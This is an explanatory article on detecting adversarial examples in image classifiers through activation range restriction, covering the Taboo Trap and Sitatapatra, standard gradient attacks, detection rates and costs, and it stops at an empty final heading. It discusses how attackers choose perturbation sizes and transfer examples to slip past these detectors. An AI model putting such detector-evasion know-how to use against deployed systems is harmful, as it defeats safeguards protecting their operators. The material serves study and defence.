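# Detecting adversarial examples by restricting activation ranges, and why the method fails under covariate shift

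## Adversarial examples, hidden activations and detectors

Activation range restriction is a method for detecting attacks on neural networks. A developer trains a network so that chosen activations, the numbers it computes internally, stay within set limits on ordinary inputs. If a later input pushes one past its limit, the system flags that input as a possible attack. Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues proposed the best-known version, intended for small devices with little spare computing power, in *The Taboo Trap* (2019). The check compares each chosen activation with its limit, which takes very little computation. But an attacker who works out the limits can try to stay within them, and a harmless change in the inputs can cause a false alarm.

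### What a network computes

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". The picture enters as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey-scale image and three per pixel for a colour one, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the whole classifier as a chain of functions:

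F = softmax ∘ Fₙ ∘ … ∘ F₂ ∘ F₁

The first layer, F₁, takes the pixels as input, F₂ takes the output of F₁, and so on. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

The hidden layers are the layers of units between input and output. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through a non-linear function. The most common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which returns max(0, z), so positive sums pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. The function's output is the unit's activation.

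Suppose a ReLU unit has three inputs, the weights 1, 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.5. For the inputs 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the sum is 0.2 + 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so the activation is 1.0. For the inputs 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, the sum is −0.1, which ReLU sets to 0. A ReLU activation is never negative, but it has no upper limit.

Most image networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The resulting grid of activations is called a feature map, and a layer produces one feature map for each set of weights. The first layer of one small network in Carlini and Wagner's experiments has 64 sets of 3×3 weights. A 32×32-pixel picture therefore produces 64 feature maps and roughly 60,000 activations in that layer alone, which is a lot for a detector to monitor even though the network is small.

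Training means adjusting the weights and biases to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on labelled examples. Research on range restriction often uses the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small grey-scale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026)). All three are small by present standards. ImageNet, the usual larger test, has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, according to *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

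### Small changes that alter the answer

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an attacker could alter a network's answer almost at will by making a change too small to notice. The change has to be carefully chosen. In the notation of *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), the attacker starts from an image x with a correct label and looks for a perturbation δ, of size at most ε, that makes the network give x + δ a wrong label.

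The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change to any single input value (the L∞ norm) unless a paper states another measure. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight steps. Some attacks instead use the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, or the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels differ.

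*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. The three-input unit illustrates this. If the attacker raises the two inputs with positive weights by 0.1 and lowers the input with a negative weight by 0.1, every change increases the sum. The sum rises by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.4, and the activation goes from 1.0 to 1.4. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the rise is εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs even when the limit ε stays fixed. A unit connected to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of average size 0.05, would gain about 4.8 at ε = 8/255. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel out.

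(A unit in the first convolutional layer usually covers only a small patch, 27 values for a 3×3 window on a colour image. In those networks the effect has to build up over several layers.)

### The attacks

Someone with a copy of the network can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. Most standard attacks follow this gradient.

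The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every input value by ε in one step, in whichever direction increases the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). At ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness scale, a simple MNIST classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits, which people could still read.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps of the same kind. After each step, it clips the image so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε.

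Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same loop from a random starting point inside the permitted region, often with several restarts. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

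*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as linear near the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes) and repeats until the label flips, without a fixed ε. Its perturbations were typically about five times smaller than those of FGSM. An image that has only just crossed the boundary may change the hidden activations very little, so DeepFool examples would probably be hard for a range-based detector to catch.

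The Carlini-Wagner attack finds adversarial examples by minimising ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f reaches zero once the logit of the attacker's chosen class exceeds all the others. It also searches for the smallest constant c that still produces a wrong label. The resulting perturbation is very small, but finding it takes thousands of steps. Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attack succeeded every time. A low success rate for existing attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

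### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs a network for these calculations, but it doesn't have to be the network under attack. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* already reported that adversarial examples made on one network often worked on another with a different number of layers or different training data, a property called transferability. It lets an attacker train a substitute network, attack that, and send the results to the real target. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated this with a phone app. When they pointed the phone's camera at printed copies of altered pictures, the app mislabelled a washing machine, even though they had built the attack without access to the app's model.

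Adversarial examples made on one network rarely fool another every time. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network to resist FGSM and another normally. The resistant network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made on the ordinary network, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made on the resistant one.

Researchers sort attackers by what they know:

- A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights and the workings of any detector.
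- A grey-box attacker knows the design of the defence but not its key. For range restriction, the key is the secret choice of ranges, or of units to monitor, that differs from one trained copy of a network to another.
- A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs.

The term "grey-box" causes some confusion. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a 2021 survey by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, defines a grey-box attacker as one who knows the training data but not the network's architecture, and uses a separate scale for knowledge of the detector. The distinction matters when reading results, because an attacker can know every weight of a classifier and still not know that a detector is in use. A test against that attacker is little evidence of how the detector would perform against one who knows about it.

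### Resisting attacks or detecting them

One response is to build a classifier that gives the right answer anyway. The main method is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues express as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. The inner step searches for the perturbation of each training image that most increases the loss, in practice with PGD, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. In 2017, this method produced a CIFAR-10 network with 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attacks tested.

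Robustness has improved since then but remains incomplete. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 5.9 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the strongest of four leading robust classifiers examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) scores 79.7% on unaltered images and 62.3% under attack, at a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255. By comparison, Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary network whose CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 94.78% to 0% under attack. The robust models' scores under attack are upper limits, because a stronger attack may find perturbations that current attacks miss. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness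 to small bounded perturbations as "largely unsolved to this day".

A detector instead leaves the label unchanged and adds a warning that the input looks wrong. Shumailov and colleagues compare this to intrusion detection on a computer network, where a warning gives the operator a chance to respond. After a warning, a phone using face recognition can ask for a passcode, a vehicle can slow down, and a bank can pass a suspicious cheque to a clerk. An attacker must now cause the wrong label and avoid triggering the warning. How much this helps depends on whether the system has a safe fallback, since a car that flags a road sign as suspicious must still act at the junction.

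### Counting hits and false alarms

Evaluating a detector requires both its detection rate, which is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. A detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100%. A detector that never flags anything has a rate of 0% for both.

Detection rate and false positive rate can mislead even when given together. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and that 100 of the million images it checks in a day are attacks. It catches 95 of them but also raises 49,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 530 is genuine. The people who investigate the alarms will soon start ignoring them. When attacks are rare, the false positive rate largely determines whether a detector is usable.

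That rate also depends on which ordinary inputs occur. Let p(x) be the probability that an input x occurs, and p(y | x) the probability that y is its correct label. Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a traffic camera trained on daytime pictures undergoes covariate shift at dusk, when dark pictures, once rare, become common but the correct label for any given picture stays the same. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) gives a similar case, a change in the brightness of every test image, which should not cause any errors.

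The activations still shift. Halving the three inputs of the unit described earlier, from 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.25, lowers its activation from 1.0 to 0.25. Other units, with negative weights on bright pixels, will become more active when the image darkens, and some may cross their limits without an attack.

### Why limit the ranges at all

An attack that changes the label has to change the logits, which it can do only by changing the hidden activations. Range restriction is based on the hope that adversarial perturbations often produce unusually high activations in some hidden units. Goodfellow's linear argument gives one reason to expect this, since an attacker gains most by aligning many small changes so that they shift the same sums in the same direction, and a ReLU has no upper limit.

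Salvatore and colleagues collected images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to a class with more than 90% probability. These images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, while natural images of a class varied along roughly 10 to 20. The network therefore assigns high probabilities across a large region that contains almost no natural images, and ordinary training does little to keep activations moderate there.

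An activation range is the interval in which an activation should stay on ordinary inputs, and its upper end is the threshold. If ordinary images keep the three-input unit below 1.2, a threshold of 1.2 lets the original input (activation 1.0) pass and flags the perturbed one (1.4). But if the attacker needed to lower this unit's activation, the opposite changes would reduce it to 0.6, well inside the range, and the detector would not flag the input. Many small shifts spread over thousands of units could also change the label without any single activation crossing its threshold. In a network with ordinary training, activations vary widely from one image to the next, so thresholds must be high to avoid constant false alarms. Retraining the network to keep its activations low on ordinary inputs allows lower thresholds, which leave an attacker less room to raise activations undetected.

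## The Taboo Trap: training a network to keep its activations below thresholds

The Taboo Trap applies this kind of retraining in its simplest form. Shumailov, Zhao, Mullins and Anderson, at Cambridge, posted it in November 2018 and revised it a year later. The car-parts maker Bosch partly funded the work, and driver assistance was one of the problems that motivated it. Anderson (2021), in *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, suggests that an alarm may be enough where attacks are rare and don't scale. In a blog post, Anderson writes that a saboteur could cause a crash by projecting a misleading image onto a motorway bridge, but could do so just as easily by stealing some traffic cones.

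The name comes from a comparison with children. Anderson and Shumailov, in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe a well-spoken child who starts school and within a week or two is using words that would shock a grandmother, a sign that the child has met new company. In the network, the taboo is an activation above its threshold.

### Setting the thresholds

The developer starts with a trained classifier and runs all N training images through it. For image n, layer l produces a block of activations, A(n, l), containing X × Y × C numbers, where X and Y are the width and height of the feature maps and C is the number of feature maps. For each image and layer, the developer keeps only the largest of these numbers.

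The threshold for the layer, α(l), is a percentile of those maxima:

α(l) = Percentile_p [ max A(1, l), max A(2, l), … , max A(N, l) ]

The pth percentile is the value that p% of the numbers fall below. Where Shumailov and colleagues state their setting, they use the 1st percentile. With 50,000 training images, about 49,500 then have a maximum above the threshold, so a detector switched on before retraining would flag almost everything. A threshold at the 99th percentile would instead let nearly all ordinary images pass. The 1st-percentile threshold is deliberately too low for the existing network, which is then retrained to keep its activations below it.

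Each layer has a single threshold for all its units. This takes almost no memory, but it is crude. In a layer with a threshold of 3.1, a unit that normally peaks at 0.5 can rise to six times its usual maximum without triggering an alarm.

### Retraining, with five images

Suppose there are only five training images, and one layer has the maxima shown below. The lowest, 3.1, serves as the 1st percentile and becomes the threshold.

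| Training image | Layer maximum | Amount above 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 0 |
| B | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| D | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| E | 6.0 | 2.9 |

Images B, C, D and E break the threshold, so the detector would have a false positive rate of 80% on its own training images. Retraining has to find new weights that keep all five images at or below 3.1 while still giving them the right labels. To do this, Shumailov and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

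L = L_SGD + λ Σ f_t(A_n), summed over the B images in a batch

L_SGD is the ordinary classification loss. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of images.) The transform function, f_t, turns an image's activations into a penalty for breaking the thresholds, and λ sets how much that penalty counts relative to the classification loss. "The Taboo Trap" calls λ the "alarm rate", which is confusing because λ doesn't measure how often the alarm goes off.

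Suppose that after retraining, the five maxima are 2.6, 2.7, 2.9, 2.8 and 3.0. If one activation in the layer reaches 3.3 on a new input, the detector flags the input, because no training image goes above 3.0 and the higher value suggests that the input is unusual. In the original network, 3.3 would have been unremarkable, since four of the five training images went higher.

Low activations on ordinary images don't guarantee that the threshold will detect adversarial examples, though. Suppose retraining halves every weight and bias in this layer and doubles the weights that the next layer applies to its outputs. Because ReLU scales positive sums in proportion, the maxima fall to 1.55, 1.7, 1.95, 2.1 and 3.0, all below the threshold, and the network gives exactly the same answers as before. But the activations of adversarial examples have halved too, so a threshold of 3.1 in the new network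 flags the same inputs as a threshold of 6.2 in the old one. Retraining helps only if it lowers activations on ordinary images by more than it lowers them on adversarial examples. The loss has no term that directly encourages this, because training uses no adversarial examples, so experiments are needed to find out whether it happens.

Shumailov and colleagues retrain the network in a loop. They train for a number of epochs (passes through the training data), check how many test images raise the alarm, and stop when none do. If the loss isn't falling, they increase λ and reduce the learning rate, which is the size of each weight adjustment. If the developers later measure the false positive rate on the same test images, it will look lower than it would on new ones, because those images were used to decide when to stop training.

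### Two problems in the printed formulas

For the percentile detector, the paper defines the transform function like this:

f_t(A_n) = λ Σ f_p(a, α(l)), summed over every activation a in every layer l

f_p(a, α) = 1 if a ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

So f_t is the number of violations multiplied by λ. The loss also contains λ, so a literal reading applies it twice. Anyone who implements this as printed will have two problems.

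Training cannot reduce a count by following its gradient. Image E, at 6.0, adds one to the count. If a small change in the weights lowers its activation to 5.9, it still adds one, so the gradient is zero and training gets no signal that the change helped. The gradient is zero at every activation value except the threshold itself, where the count jumps and has no gradient.

The penalty therefore has to depend on the size of the violation. One choice is max(0, a − α), the amount by which the activation exceeds its threshold. If each image in the example has one activation above 3.1, the total penalty is 0.3 + 0.8 + 1.1 + 2.9 = 5.1, and lowering image E's activation from 6.0 to 5.9 reduces it to 5.0. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up system by largely the same team, also uses a penalty that depends on size. It passes each activation through a polynomial, then adds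 the whole result to the penalty if it is above a limit and nothing if it is below. The Taboo Trap paper describes the aim as minimising the values of over-excited activations. The count is probably a mistake in the write-up and not in the experiments, which could hardly have worked with it.

The other problem is the alarm. The printed rule flags an input when f_t(A_n) ≥ 0. A count is never negative, so this rule would flag every input, including one that breaks no threshold at all. The working rule must be f_t(A_n) > 0, which means that at least one activation has broken its threshold. That agrees with the authors' description in words, where the alarm goes off if any activation is greater than the threshold for its layer. (The words and the formula still differ on exact ties. Image A, at precisely 3.1, counts as a violation under the formula but not under the description. With real activations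 this will rarely matter.)

### What the detector caught

Shumailov and colleagues tested three networks with the restriction in place. LeNet5, a small digit classifier, labelled 99% of unaltered MNIST images correctly. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, M-CifarNet, which has 1.3 million parameters, was correct 89% of the time, and ResNet18, a deeper network, 95%. The restriction therefore did little or no harm to accuracy.

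The detection rates below cover only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier. They were measured with thresholds that, according to the authors, keep the false positive rate under 1%.

| Attack | LeNet5 | M-CifarNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 27% | 6% | 16% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.08 | 73% | 30% | 91% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 88% | 64% | 92% |
| PGD, ε = 0.07 | 63% | 79% | 94% |
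| PGD, ε = 0.5 or 1.0 | 64% | 79% | 94% |
| DeepFool, 1 step | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepFool, 3 steps | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 14% | 3% | 5% |

For FGSM, detection depends almost entirely on perturbation size. On ResNet18, the detection rate rises from 1% at ε = 0.02 to 92% at ε = 0.1, with most of the increase between 0.04 and 0.08. At the usual limit for CIFAR-10 attacks, 8/255 (about 0.03), the detector would probably catch between 1% and 16% of successful FGSM examples on ResNet18 and about 5% on M-CifarNet.

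An attacker who uses a one-step attack and can choose ε will look for the value that gets the most images past both the classifier and the detector. At ε = 0.04, ResNet18 mislabels 65% of the altered images and the detector misses 84% of those, so about 55% of all the altered images get a wrong label without an alarm. That share is lower at both a smaller ε (40% at 0.02) and a larger one (8% at 0.1). These figures include a few images that the network would have mislabelled anyway. M-CifarNet does much worse, with 92% of the altered images getting a wrong label without an alarm at ε = 0.02.

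The detector catches 94% of PGD examples on ResNet18, even though PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM. PGD keeps increasing the loss until it runs out of steps, which can push an image far past the decision boundary and raise its activations. The detection rates barely change between ε = 0.07 and ε = 1.0, although a limit of 1.0 would let the attacker replace every pixel. Something other than ε, perhaps the size or number of steps, must have kept the changes about the same size in all these runs.

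On the CIFAR-10 networks the detector misses nearly all DeepFool examples, as expected from their very small perturbations. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) similarly reports, for a different detector that also reads activations, that adversarial examples misclassified with high confidence tend to produce more abnormal activation patterns, while those changed just enough to flip the label are sometimes hard to detect. The Taboo Trap's detection rates track how far an attack goes beyond the change needed to flip the label, which is different from how well it fools the classifier.

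On ResNet18, the detector oddly caught DeepFool's failed attacks far more often than its successful ones. After five steps the network still labelled 26% of the altered images correctly, and the detector flagged 71% of those, compared with 5% of the images that had fooled the network. This is probably because DeepFool alters an image more the longer the network keeps labelling it correctly. An operator might still find these alarms useful as evidence that someone is attacking, although they don't stop the images that succeed.

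### How firm is the false positive rate?

The claim of under 1% seems to conflict with the baseline row in the same paper's results, where Shumailov and colleagues report a detection rate of 0.02 on correctly labelled images for all three networks. If the baseline means unaltered images, as its accuracy figures suggest, and 0.02 is a share like the other entries, then the detector flagged 2% of those images. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

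Either figure would be a problem in the car that motivated this line of work. With a camera taking 30 frames a second, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would raise a false alarm about every three seconds on average. The alarms would cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, but there would still be too many for the car to brake at each one. Anderson and Shumailov suggest treating each violation as a signal and raising an alarm only when the signals pass some further limit. This could reduce false alarms, but it would also make an attack that needs only a few frames harder to detect.

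### Three transform functions

A developer can forbid other sets of activations besides everything above a percentile. Shumailov and colleagues trained LeNet5 with three different transform functions, each time reaching about 99% accuracy with a stated false positive rate under 1%:

- f₁ uses the 1st-percentile threshold in every layer.
- f₂ keeps activations between 0 and 1, in the first layer only.
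- f₃ allows activations from 0 to 1, from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5 in every layer, and forbids everything between and above those ranges.

(The paper labels the last two both as f₂ in the text, but the results show three separate functions.)

| Attack on LeNet5 | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.4 | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| PGD, ε = 0.07, 5 steps | 94% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 1% | 12% | 6% |

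It is a little surprising that f₃ works at all, since the network has to classify digits while keeping its activations out of the gaps. f₂ does about as well as f₁ using only one layer, which suggests that in this small network the disturbance from FGSM and PGD is already detectable in the first layer.

The Taboo Trap concludes that different attacks exploit particular layers and ranges, so a defender could choose a function to suit the expected attacker. The evidence for this is thin. In the main results, LeNet5 with a percentile threshold caught 14% of five-step DeepFool examples, and the cost comparison gives the same figure for the 1st percentile. In this comparison, the 1st percentile catches 1%. For PGD at ε = 0.07, the figures are 63% in the main results and 94% here, although the number of steps may differ. If two copies of LeNet5 with what seems to be the same rule can differ this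 much, the gap between 1% and 12% for two different rules may come from chance differences in training. Testing this would require training several copies with each rule.

None of the three functions does much against DeepFool. "The Taboo Trap" suggests that a more advanced function might help, but replacing the single threshold per layer with a pattern of allowed and forbidden ranges didn't.

### The cost of a check

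The case for the Taboo Trap depends heavily on its price, and Shumailov and colleagues compare it with two earlier detectors, both from 2017.

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses an autoencoder, a second network that learns to copy its input to its output. It is trained only on ordinary images, so it copies those well and unfamiliar images badly. The detector rejects an image that differs too much from its copy. A reformer then passes the remaining images through an autoencoder to remove some of the smaller perturbations, and gives the copies to the classifier.

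SafetyNet uses the classifier's hidden activations, as the Taboo Trap does, but keeps more of the information in them. Lu and colleagues record which side of a threshold each unit's activation falls on in a late layer, producing a long code for the whole layer. A support vector machine, a classifier that compares new cases with stored examples, then decides whether the code looks more like those of natural images or those of adversarial examples. SafetyNet can therefore detect an attack from a strange combination of activations even when each one is moderate, which the Taboo Trap cannot do. But SafetyNet needs adversarial examples to train on, and it has to compare each new code with many stored ones.

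Cost here means multiply-accumulate operations, the basic step of adding up weighted inputs. LeNet5 needs 961,000 of them to classify one image.

| Detector on LeNet5 | FGSM, ε = 0.8 | DeepFool | Added operations | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo Trap | 99% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| MagNet | 100% | 100% | 190,000 (20%) | 297 |
| SafetyNet, one layer | 92% | 82% | 34.81 million (3,622%) | 5.95 million |
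| SafetyNet, three layers | 98% | 92% | 21.77 million (2,265%) | 4.86 million |

The figure of zero extra computation for the Taboo Trap leaves out the comparisons with the thresholds, but these add very little. A unit with a 3×3 window across 64 feature maps performs 576 multiplications to compute its activation, and the check adds a single comparison. SafetyNet needs 23 to 36 times as much computation as the classifier it protects, which is too much for a small battery-powered device.

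MagNet is the stronger competitor. It catches all the DeepFool examples, while the Taboo Trap catches one in seven. Detection adds 20% to the computation, and the reformer, which that figure leaves out, adds more. A device that can spare the computation gets far better detection and possibly fewer false alarms. In their own MNIST tests, Meng and Chen set each of MagNet's two detectors to reject at most 0.1% of ordinary validation images.

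The near-perfect FGSM column shows that all the detectors catch drastic changes, but it is weak evidence that they would detect the subtler changes an attacker would want to make. Its ε of 0.8 can turn a white pixel dark grey, and is more than three times what FGSM needed against a simple MNIST classifier. SafetyNet was trained on DeepFool examples, which gives it an advantage in the DeepFool column. MagNet's 100% applies to attackers who ignore the detector. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated it with only slightly larger perturbations. Meng and Chen, who designed MagNet, had already found that its performance fell sharply when the attacker knew its parameters. The Taboo Trap's figures also come from attacks on the classifier alone, so they don't show how well it detects attacks designed to evade it.

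Lu and colleagues also tried a check that takes almost no computation. They rejected an image if the classifier's second-highest probability was more than a quarter of its highest, a sign that the classifier was unsure. On CIFAR-10 this caught 63% of DeepFool examples designed to evade their detector, but it also rejected 7% of ordinary images. Such a check might catch some of the adversarial examples that the Taboo Trap misses. To pass it, an attacker has to make the classifier more confident in the wrong label, which means pushing the image further past the decision boundary and risks raising the activations. The false positive rate would be a serious drawback, and the combination would need testing.

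### Does it stop cheap attacks?

Shumailov and colleagues designed the Taboo Trap to reject, at scale and on low-cost hardware, attacks that need little computation. They acknowledge that iterative methods such as DeepFool, or PGD with a binary search for the smallest sufficient change, can break it. They don't aim to catch these attacks because, they argue, such attacks require an attacker who can refine each example over many steps. They consider the typical low-computation attack to be FGSM with a large ε, whose examples transfer well enough for an attacker to prepare them once and use them against many devices.

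The detector works well against that particular attack. On ResNet18 it catches more than 90% of successful FGSM examples at ε = 0.08 and above, with almost no extra computation. A manufacturer without the computing resources to run MagNet would be better off with this detector than with none, as long as it can tolerate the false alarms.

The Taboo Trap's distinction between attacks that need little computation and attacks that need a lot doesn't hold up well, because DeepFool needs very little. Five steps against a ten-class network require at most about 50 gradient calculations. For LeNet5, that is roughly 150 million multiply-accumulate operations, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. The attacker's main requirement is access to the network or a good substitute for it, which FGSM also needs.

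Transferability gives the argument more support, but only for some networks. In their *Sitatapatra* experiments, Shumailov and colleagues made adversarial examples on one ordinary network and tried them on a second copy with different starting weights. For ResNet18, DeepFool examples cut the first copy's accuracy to about 1% and left the second at 88%, so small, finely adjusted changes didn't travel. For M-CifarNet, the same attack brought the second copy down to 27%. FGSM at only ε = 0.02 brought it down to 24%. An attacker doesn't need a large ε to attack many M-CifarNet devices at once, and at ε = 0.02 the Taboo Trap caught just 4% of the examples that fooled this network. (The transfer tests used networks without range restriction, and examples might transfer less well between restricted ones.)

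M-CifarNet is also much closer than ResNet18 to what a low-cost device would run. The authors note that detection was better in networks with more capacity for the task. They compared only two networks on CIFAR-10, so the cause could be some other difference in design, but these results suggest that the method works worse on the low-cost devices that most need it. Against FGSM at ε = 0.1, the largest size in the main tests, M-CifarNet's detector misses 36% of successful adversarial examples.

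Shumailov and colleagues propose giving each version of a product its own key, so that if an attacker buys and studies a mass-market device, the adversarial examples made on it fail on the industrial version. The three-function test shows that a developer can train networks with different activation ranges at similar accuracy, but not that adversarial examples made on one of them would raise the alarm on another.

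## Sitatapatra: secret ranges as keys

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues ran that missing test in 2019 with Sitatapatra. They consider a manufacturer that sells the same vision system to banks and to the mass market. An attacker buys the mass-market camera and experiments on it until they find an image it misclassifies. If the bank's camera runs an identical network, it misclassifies the image too, even though the attacker has never used that camera.

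The transfer results for M-CifarNet showed that training the bank's network separately, from different starting weights, doesn't reliably stop adversarial images from transferring to it. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues therefore train each copy of the network to keep its activations in different ranges. An adversarial image made using the cheap camera's network should then either fail to fool the bank's network or push one of its activations out of range.

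### A public design and a secret key

The idea comes from cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. A camera manufacturer can't expect to keep its design secret, because anyone who buys a camera can study it. But the manufacturer can give different customers different keys, as Shumailov and colleagues had already proposed for the Taboo Trap.

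Shumailov, Gao and colleagues call Sitatapatra the first attempt to produce enough sufficiently varied networks to stop adversarial examples from transferring between them, but keyed defences already existed. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) keeps the structure of the hidden layers and changes the output layer so that the network produces a secret code for each class instead of a score. With ten classes, the network can assign an input to any of the ten or flag it as adversarial. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) add a secret transform to the classifier. They assume the attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can see the output for any input.

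*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) sets two conditions for a secret used as a key: the defender must be able to replace it efficiently if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract it. The paper's example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to the network's output, which an attacker can find by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Sitatapatra's keys can be replaced, but only slowly, because each new key requires another training run. Whether Sitatapatra meets the second condition is harder to judge, since an attacker may be able to infer the ranges from a device's alarms.

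### The detector and the guard

Sitatapatra adds two parts to a network. The detector passes each activation a through a polynomial, in these experiments a quadratic:

f_k(a) = k₂a² + k₁a + k₀

The three coefficients and a limit t make up the key. During training, the penalty is

R = Σ f_k(a), summed over the activations for which f_k(a) > t

As in the Taboo Trap, training adds this penalty to the classification loss, and the detector later uses the same rule to flag inputs as adversarial. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues found that narrower ranges made the networks harder to train but improved detection.

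The guard changes the activations themselves. For each feature map c in a layer, it calculates the average activation, m_c. It then multiplies the list of averages by a square matrix W, scales each result by a factor v_c, and multiplies every activation in the feature map by the outcome:

s = v ⊙ (Wm)

a′ = s_c · a, for every activation a in feature map c

(The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry.) The key seeds the guard, so different copies scale their feature maps differently. Suppose a layer has two feature maps with averages of 0.2 and 0.6, and every v_c is 1. If the first row of W is (1, 0.5), the guard multiplies the first feature map by 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If another key makes that row (0.5, 0), the guard multiplies the same map by 0.1. An attacker who follows the gradient on one copy therefore exploits a scaling pattern that the other copy doesn't share.

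The guard is meant to diffuse gradients, so its apparent robustness could come from gradient masking, which Carlini and colleagues warn about. A defence that masks gradients stops gradient-based attacks without removing the adversarial examples they search for. One way to test for this is to estimate gradients numerically, by changing the input slightly and observing the output. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues ran attacks that do this, but only on M-CifarNet because the attacks take so long.

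### What four published keys permit

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues list four of their keys. ReLU activations are never negative, so solving each key's inequality for a ≥ 0 gives the activations it allows. For example, 2a² + 3a + 5 < 6 simplifies to 2a² + 3a − 1 < 0, which holds for non-negative a below (−3 + √17)/4, or about 0.28. The last two columns of the table show the results for activations of 0.25 and 9.

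| Key | Permitted activations | 0.25 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a² + 4a + 5 < 6 | 0 to 0.22 | alarm | alarm |
| 2a² + 3a + 5 < 6 | 0 to 0.28 | passes | alarm |
| 0.1a² − a + 2 < 3 | 0 to 10.9 | passes | passes |
| a² − 22a + 120 < 10 | 7.7 to 14.3 | alarm | passes |

Three of the four keys are equivalent to a single upper threshold, as in the Taboo Trap, except that the developer chooses the number instead of taking a percentile. The polynomial still affects training, because it determines how steeply the penalty rises, but the alarm needs only the threshold. A manufacturer could calculate the 0.28 in advance and have the camera make one comparison per activation, without evaluating a quadratic.

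The remaining key is strange because it permits only values from 7.7 to 14.3, while ReLU units often output zero. At zero, the key's polynomial equals 120, far above the limit of 10. Read literally, the key requires every monitored unit to output at least 7.7 on every ordinary image. But a ReLU unit that never outputs zero passes its sum through unchanged, so a layer of such units is linear, and a network with only linear layers can't learn much. Perhaps the working detector ignored zeros or applied this key to only some layers.

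### How many keys are there?

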